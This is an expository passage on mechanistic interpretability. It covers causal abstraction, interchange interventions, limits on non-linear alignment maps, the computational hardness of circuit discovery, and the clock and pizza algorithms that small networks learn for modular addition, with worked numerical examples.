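*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) distinguishes methods that describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs from methods that recover the algorithm it implements. Fitting a tree is a method of the first kind, however accurate the tree is. A tree fitted to the lender's decisions in the five existing districts can summarise its policy on half a page, which might be all a regulator wants. But the tree can't show whether the lender ran the list program or the income program, because it would be the same in either case.

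Atari Pong is a more extreme case. VIPER's tree receives seven numbers, including the position and speed of the ball and of the paddle. The network it copies receives only images of the screen, so it has to locate the ball before it can respond. The two agree on actions well enough for both to score a perfect 21 in 50 games, but the tree doesn't show how the network extracts this information from the images.

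Access to the network's activations might fill the gap, though more queries would not. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns networks into decision trees in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. It is faster than any known algorithm that learns trees from data or queries. The speed depends on the assumption that the network's activations already represent the paths down from the tree's root as directions. If they do, the algorithm can read off the paths instead of searching for them. Other researchers have fitted trees to single neurons inside a network that plays Othello, or recovered whole programs from a network's internals.

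## Proofs about whether an account of a mechanism is unique and findable

A researcher who can see every activation still needs a standard for deciding which algorithm a network runs. The most developed standard is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simpler algorithm, stated in concepts people understand, is a faithful interpretation of a network. They point out that the network's weights and activation functions already account for every output, but in a form people can't follow.

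### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction connects an algorithm to a network through a map, also called an alignment. The map assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of neurons and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from the group's activations. The groups cannot overlap, but they need not include every neuron.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always match. Let $i$ be an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ the translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The requirement is

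$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

One example is a network that receives three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and its output is $h_1 + h_2$. None of the adding networks here has a ReLU step, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The proposed algorithm computes a partial sum $p = a + b$, then adds $c$. The map assigns $p$ to the neuron $h_1$.

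To test this, the researcher runs the network on (2, 3, 4), which gives 9, and on (5, 1, 8), which gives 14. The partial sum in the second run is 6. Setting $p = 6$ while the algorithm runs on the first input makes it output 6 + 4 = 10. When the researcher copies $h_1$ from the second run into the first, the network also outputs 10. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the exact result beforehand.

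A rival algorithm computes $q = b + c$ first and then adds $a$. It gives the same sum for every input, so no black-box test can distinguish the two. In the second run $q$ is 9, so the output after the swap should be 2 + 9 = 11 if the network uses the rival algorithm. Copying $h_1$ gives 10, copying $h_2$ gives 13 and copying both gives 14, so the rival fails because no choice of neurons gives 11.

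Many networks do not keep each variable in a neuron of its own. Suppose another adding network mixes $p$ and $c$ across both neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8p + 0.6c, \qquad h_2 = -0.6p + 0.8c, \qquad \text{output} = 1.4h_1 + 0.2h_2.$$

The network still adds correctly, but copying $h_1$ from the second run now gives 13.48 and copying $h_2$ gives 9.52. To change $p$ alone, the researcher has to rotate the activation vector so that $p$ and $c$ each have their own axis, replace $p$, and rotate the vector back. The neurons then hold 7.2 and −0.4, and the output is 10, which matches the algorithm's output. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases. They illustrate this with a model that computes "and" from two inputs after rotating them by 20 degrees.

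In a large model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find it, distributed alignment search. The researcher decides how many dimensions each variable will occupy, then trains the rotation to make the network's answers after interchange interventions match the algorithm's. The rotation is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on separate test data after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

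### Several accounts can pass

Interchange interventions can leave more than one candidate. A third adding network copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ into three hidden neurons and adds all three at the output. If the map assigns the partial sum $a + b$ to the first two neurons together, copying their values from the second run gives 5 + 1 + 4 = 10, which is correct for the algorithm that starts with $a + b$. If the map instead assigns $b + c$ to the last two neurons, copying their values gives 2 + 1 + 8 = 11, which is correct for the rival. An algorithm that starts with $a + c$ also passes. All three pass every such test, although no single neuron holds a partial sum. They would all fail if the researcher required each variable to correspond to one neuron.

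Circuits can be ambiguous too. XOR is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check for "$a$ without $b$" or "$b$ without $a$". Another is to check for "at least one" and "not both". The following network has two neurons for each:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \quad u_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

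$$\text{score} = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - 2u_4$$

The network answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| $a$ | $b$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | $u_4$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons $u_1$ and $u_2$ still compute XOR when $u_3$ and $u_4$ are switched off, and $u_3$ and $u_4$ still compute it when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are switched off. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six compute XOR on their own, but only these two pairs are minimal, meaning that removing either neuron breaks the computation. Within each isolated pair, the matching algorithm passes every interchange intervention. A researcher looking for a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour could find either pair and stop.

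Interventions on the whole network are a stricter test. For the input (1, 0), setting $u_1$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to 1, and the answer stays at 1, but the algorithm built on "$a$ without $b$" predicts 0. The other algorithm fails in a similar way when $u_3$ is set to zero. The network computes XOR twice, so neither small circuit is a complete account of it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two general ways to explain a network. Bottom-up methods isolate a circuit and then interpret its components. Top-down methods propose algorithms and try to align each with the network. Sun and Toneva report that neither gives a unique explanation, because one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. They also treat successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient, since a network that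 doesn't run the algorithm may still align with it. The next section describes a case in which researchers published rival accounts of the same kind of trained network.

### When the map is too powerful

A rotation is a very limited kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. (Perfect here means for interventions that copy in values from other runs, the kind researchers normally use.) The assumptions are:

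- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

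The map can work like a huge lookup table. Each layer's activations identify the input, so the table can contain the answer that the algorithm would give after any swap. Some activation vector makes the network produce that answer, and the table can return that vector. The network then gives the predicted output even though the algorithm is in the table.

The proof doesn't apply to the first adding network because that network loses information. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4) produce identical activations. After a swap that sets $b + c$ to 9, the rival algorithm must output 11 for the first input and 12 for the second, and no map can get both from the same activations. This exception probably doesn't extend to language models, because Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep all their inputs distinct, provided the arithmetic is exact.

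A proof that a map exists does not mean anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained maps of increasing power. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, both for an algorithm that compares the items in each pair and for one that compares only the first pair. This would normally suggest that the variables are easier to locate in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the most powerful map reached over 80 per cent accuracy for the algorithm that makes both comparisons.

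For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every map. This algorithm copied the first item into a variable and worked out the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this case, since the first item seems to be recoverable from the activations.

They repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of language models released in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse, and the answer depends on it. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. The maps were somewhat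 less accurate on fully trained versions of the two smallest models than on the untrained versions.

The theorem assumes a network that can do its task, so it does not cover these results on untrained models. An untrained model has no procedure for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so a perfect score on it must come from the map. The same score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence about that model.

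Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variables that a network stores in another form, and there is evidence that language models have some. But if they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

### Reasons to restrict the map

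Researchers could respond by restricting the map, but they would need to justify the restriction on grounds other than a high score, because more powerful maps tend to score higher.

One possible reason to favour linear maps is that the network itself has to read the variable, and the next layer can read a direction in a single step. If a researcher needs an eight-layer map to extract a value, the network may also need several more layers to extract it, or may never do so. This does not prove that every variable a network uses is linear, since the next layer can also combine many neurons.

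The training history of the 410-million-parameter model provides some evidence that linear maps pick up something the model has learned. The model began to learn the sentence task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most powerful maps were nearly perfect from the random starting weights onwards. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition about linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

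Generalisation is another possible test. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map's accuracy on the test sentences was low. This suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names, because a map that had found the model's own variable for word order should work for any name. Researchers could require a map to work on new names and to fail on an untrained copy of the network. The most powerful maps here would have failed both requirements.

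The same problem arose earlier with complex probes. Proposed remedies included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over probes was never settled. For causal abstraction, they recommend choosing the map case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear and explicitly trading off complexity against accuracy elsewhere.

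### Comparing two networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva address the more modest problem of whether two networks share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition independent of any such level had pathological results.

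Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so one method generates a sample by altering components of each model that play no causal part in the behaviour. This should change the model without changing its algorithm. The method then measures how similar two models' activations are by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other.

Each round of the method, which they call Congruity, makes two comparisons. For each model, it checks whether the model is at least as close to its own altered variant as to the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be the closer one about half the time. With $s$ the number of times it is closer in $n$ rounds, the score is

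$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if a model is closest to its own variant in ten of them, and 0 if this happens in all 20. The alterations have to be large enough, because very mild ones would leave each model closest to its own variant even if both ran the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva first checked the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflected how different the procedures were.

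They then used a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If results like this hold up, a researcher could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation.

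Their last case compared two tasks instead of two models. GPT-2 identified parts of speech in one and predicted the next token in ordinary text in the other. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, which depend largely on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the overall figure.

The method does not require guessing an algorithm, but researchers must already have found the circuit in a language model before they can alter only the irrelevant components. If that circuit is one of several, or leaves out a duplicate like the second pair in the XOR network, the variants may not preserve the real procedure. The similarity measure is also linear, so the method still relies on a form of the assumption about encoding.

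### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a network has one best circuit, finding it may take too long. A layer of 50 neurons has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subsets. Testing all of them at a million per second would take around 36 years, and each additional neuron would double the time. A better method might avoid checking every subset, and complexity theory studies how much time such methods can save.

Finding the smallest circuit in a network can be as hard as vertex cover, a problem that most computer scientists believe no method can solve efficiently in every case. An example of vertex cover is a museum that wants to place as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A network can represent this problem with one unit for each junction and one for each corridor. A corridor unit is on if at least one of its two junction units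 is on, and the output is on if every corridor unit is on. If all the units start on, the smallest circuit is the smallest set of junction units that keeps the output on when the other junction units are turned off. Those junctions are where the museum needs guards, so a fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve vertex cover efficiently.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) presents proofs that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even with many other obstacles removed, and that the task cannot be approximated. This makes it harder to approximate than the museum problem, where repeatedly choosing an unguarded corridor and putting a guard at both ends uses at most twice the minimum number of guards.

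*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how computationally hard it is to find circuits in neural networks. Sun and Toneva cite it for the claim that mechanistic interpretability is computationally prohibitive on larger models.

How hard it is to find a circuit depends on what kind of circuit is required. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Adolfi and colleagues with the idea of a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but contains at least one component it cannot do without. Such a circuit is easy to find for a fixed set of test inputs. The method is to list the neurons in any order and test circuits that keep only the first few. Because keeping no neurons fails and keeping all of them works, there must be a point in the list where adding one neuron turns failure into success. Repeatedly halving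 the range finds such a point among 50 neurons in at most six tests. But the guarantee is weak. In the XOR network, the order $u_3, u_1, u_2, u_4$ produces a quasi-minimal circuit that contains all four neurons.

These worst-case results mean that, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory, no efficient method works for every possible network. Trained networks might still have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues mention the hypothesis that networks implement their capabilities in small circuits, and a search can be much faster when the answer is small. If ten guards are enough, a search can take any unguarded corridor, try a guard at one end or the other, and repeat, which produces at most 1,024 combinations however large the museum is. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls such problems fixed-parameter tractable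 and explains that other problems stay hard even when the answer is small. Small circuits could therefore exist and still be hard to find.

Computational hardness also doesn't discredit a circuit that someone has already found. A researcher can test the circuit on many inputs without knowing whether it is the smallest one that works.

### What "the algorithm" assumes

Some claims about a network need no special assumption, such as the observations that copying one neuron changed an adding network's output from 9 to 10 and that an algorithm predicted this under a stated map. Other claims can be rejected just as firmly. The network that keeps only $a + b$ and $c$ cannot be computing $b + c$ in a later layer under any map.

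To say that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher has to assume which maps read a value the network encodes and which compute the value themselves. For linear maps, the assumption is that the network stores each variable along a direction or in a set of directions. This assumption could be false, but researchers can support it with evidence from untrained models and unfamiliar inputs.

Even then, more than one algorithm may pass, so we also need a rule for choosing between them before we can speak of *the* algorithm. The rule might fix the level of detail, or require each variable to have its own neuron, which would reject all three partial sums in the network that adds everything at once. It should also require the account to cover the whole network. In the XOR example, "at least one but not both" correctly describes two of the four neurons but leaves out the other two, and the researcher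 would discover this only by intervening while those two were still switched on.

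## Small networks trained on mathematical tasks

Researchers have recovered learned algorithms most completely in small networks trained on mathematical tasks. These tasks have exact answers and few enough inputs to test them all. The most studied is addition modulo a fixed number, in which the count goes back to 0 when it reaches that number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2.

### Addition on a circle

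Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. They found that training had arranged the numbers around circles. With modulus $P$ and a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$, and the network stores it as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes only products and sums:

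$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

For any given $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so this last step needs only a fixed set of weights.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. That is the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven answers, with one frequency and then with a second, are:

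| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The answer 2 scores highest because a cosine reaches 1 only when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of 7. With one frequency, its margin over the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 is just 0.38. The second frequency places those neighbours further from 2 on its own circle, which raises the margin to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for a large modulus. With modulus 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a margin of only 0.0015.

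### Evidence from the weights and from training

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the weights that turn numbers into vectors and found significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The rest of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers were almost entirely cosine and sine waves at these five frequencies, with an error below 0.55 per cent. Each of these ten waves corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activations. The activations along each direction closely followed the cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of their variance.

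Interventions supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss (the prediction error) significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten directions from the activations made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study how the network learned. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, and excluded loss is its loss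 on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already shifting to the circular method. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed what the network had memorised. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated measures like excluded and restricted loss. But researchers could calculate these two measures only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network, and the measures did not predict when test loss would suddenly drop.

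The account also left a gap. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that it shows what the neurons' activations contain but not how a ReLU layer, which has no multiplication step, produces it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives one way this can work. A neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2))$$

and contributes to answer $c$ with the weight $\cos(wc + \phi_1 + \phi_2)$, where the phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ shift the waves by random amounts. One neuron on its own says little about the sum. Averaged over many neurons, though, everything cancels except a positive multiple of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The paper proves that such a network's chance of answering correctly approaches 1 as neurons are added. This shows that ReLU neurons can do the job, but a trained network might not have evenly scattered phases.

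### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock. Because the clock depends on attention to help multiply the two inputs, they also trained a network whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. That network still arranged the numbers in circles and got every sum right, but it used a different method, which they called the pizza.

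The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 3 lies in the same direction but only 0.22 from the centre, and 1 + 1 lies exactly opposite, at 51.4 degrees. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on while ignoring which side of the centre it falls. For that it needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The score for an answer is approximately

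$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 6 and 3, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Other frequencies make up for this. At $k = 2$, the midpoint of 6 and 3 is 0.90 from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right and the clock network got 100 per cent.

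Researchers tell the two algorithms apart by measuring distance irrelevance. They take all input pairs with the same difference $a - b$ and measure how much the correct answer's score varies among them. They then average this over all differences and divide by the variation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, and higher if it does not. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

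A formula's fit to the outputs is weaker evidence of which algorithm a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that the terms of either one explained 81 per cent of the variance in the other's scores. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily accept the wrong algorithm.

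Zhong and colleagues moved networks between the pizza and clock algorithms by adjusting how much attention could vary. The change was sharp, and wider networks switched to the clock only when attention could vary more. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

### Two algorithms or one family

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is smaller than it looked. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that certain remainders together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no smaller factors like 7 and 13 to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. In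 the table for 5 + 4, $k = 1$ gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, while $k = 2$ gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 has a positive score at both frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, and in all three the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They treat the method as a template that networks can implement in different ways, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with a list or a queue. On that view, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at a coarse level of detail but different algorithms at a finer one, so this doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues.

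Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, as originally described, does not occur naturally. Before the ReLU step, the input to most neurons in the first feed-forward layer is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves have the same phase, that input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. In both a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group of neurons sharing a frequency, and the activations formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases of the two waves were mostly aligned in both designs.

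The two designs still don't behave identically. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also contain a wave in $a + b$, which the pizza's midpoint does not supply. The designs also remained clearly different as groups on a second measurement from Zhong and colleagues, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two inputs. But neither measurement always classified individual networks correctly. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, resembles a clock on both measurements even though its first layer has a different shape from those of the other two. The measurements therefore cannot identify a network's internal arrangement on their own. The evidence favours a common family in which the network's design influences how pizza-like the result is.

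### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. In this group, doing shuffle $b$ and then $a$ can give a different result from doing $a$ and then $b$.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all groups by a generalised version of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each operation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and gives each candidate $c$ a score based on

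$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the clock's score again.

The account explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the output scores of four networks that added modulo 113. It explained only 46 to 68 per cent in three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and 59 per cent in one trained on shuffles of five items. Another mechanism could account for much of the remaining variance in these last four networks.

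Stander, Yu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on cosets in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A coset is a class of operations that share some property. For example, the shuffles of five cards fall into five cosets of 24, according to where the top card ends up. A network that can tell which coset contains the answer narrows 120 candidates to 24, and a few such tests leave only one. McCracken and colleagues say that the networks in the two studies were trained under identical conditions, and they argue that the coset result refutes the claim that the matrix method is universal.

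Fourier analysis alone has trouble showing whether a network multiplies matrices or only checks where a card went. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the top card ends up third. Apart from a constant, its activations lie entirely within the standard representation, which is one of the two that Chughtai and colleagues list for their network with 59 per cent of variance explained. An analyst would find the standard representation in that neuron in either case.

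Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the two accounts. Their circuit uses a set of vectors that each matrix of a representation only rearranges. For the cards, these could be five vectors, one for each position. Multiplying by a shuffle's matrix moves the vectors just as the shuffle moves the cards, so the shuffles that take one given vector to another form a coset.

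Theory has since supported part of the matrix account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) argues that networks learn the irreducible representations of a finite group, the basic ones from which all others can be built. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the matrix algorithm has been proved to give correct answers, but only experiments can show that a trained network uses it. Nobody can yet predict which representations a network will learn, and they vary with the random starting weights. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the account to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where multiplying by some numbers cannot be undone and the original version doesn't apply.

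### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues. The method is based on the idea that a good explanation of a network should reduce the computation needed to prove that the network works.

Suppose a small transformer has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A brute-force proof runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Now suppose a researcher claims that attention concentrates on the largest number and that the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A program could then prove a minimum accuracy with thousands of checks instead of millions. It would measure how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096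 possible pairs, test the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and combine the worst cases.

The program has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. If the explanation is wrong or misses something important, the guaranteed minimum falls well below the true accuracy. A good explanation therefore gives a guarantee that takes little computation to check and is close to the true accuracy. If a researcher had found only one of the two working pairs in the earlier XOR network, the program would have to treat the other pair as a possible source of errors and could guarantee very little.

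Gross and colleagues used their understanding of one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list to prove guarantees about the models' accuracy. They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens such proofs, and that an explanation can be graded by how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy. Their main obstacle was that the parts of a network without visible structure each add a small error. Many of these errors may cancel in practice, but a worst-case proof has to add them up. The researchers could also do little to shorten the part of the proof that covers what attention copies.

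The method can show that an explanation is little more than a list. Zhong and colleagues described the ReLU layer of their fixed-attention network input by input. Yip and colleagues object that such a description is as large as what it describes, so it compresses nothing. They instead treat the layer as performing numerical integration, with many neurons of different phases together approximating an integral. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers obtained meaningful guarantees for modular addition and other groups, and that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. People still write these proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to using them on larger models.

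### A network trained on nuclear data

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to a subject physicists only partly understand. Their networks received the numbers of protons and neutrons in an atomic nucleus and predicted properties such as its binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart. The data covered 3,363 nuclei. Physicists have an approximate formula for binding energy, which includes a volume term that grows with the total number of particles and an asymmetry term that grows with the difference between the numbers of protons and neutrons.

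As in modular addition, each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network. After training, the network's representations of successive numbers formed a spiral, with a visible split between odd and even proton numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation. This method sometimes produces waves from data that contain none, so a spiral can be an artefact. They checked that the network kept most of its accuracy with only a few of these directions. A network trained on values from the physicists' formula instead of real measurements developed a similar spiral.

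Kitouni and colleagues then changed the spiral to see how the predictions would change. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, much like the formula's volume term. Widening it made the predictions fall more sharply on either side of their peak, which they think is probably related to the asymmetry term. These interventions show that the network uses the spiral, and they link it fairly directly to the volume term. They do not show how the later layers turn positions on the spiral into an energy, so the network's algorithm is only partly known.

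### Knowing the mathematics in advance

In all these studies, the researchers knew the relevant mathematics before they looked inside the network. Nanda and colleagues did not build circles into the network, but the Fourier transform and the angle-addition identities were already in textbooks. Kitouni and colleagues could compare their spiral with a formula from 1935.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that one group of researchers found all frequencies, with no clear pattern, in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, while another group found discrete logarithms in the weights. A number's discrete logarithm is its exponent when it is written as a power of a fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$, so 5 × 4 is $3^9$, which is 6. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when the numbers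 are in their usual order, so an analyst who doesn't think of reordering them by exponent could easily miss it.

Even for addition, many networks remain unexplained. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained, and 6 per cent of the four-layer ones, arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them in lines or complicated three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for future study.

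## Reading and changing single concepts in language models

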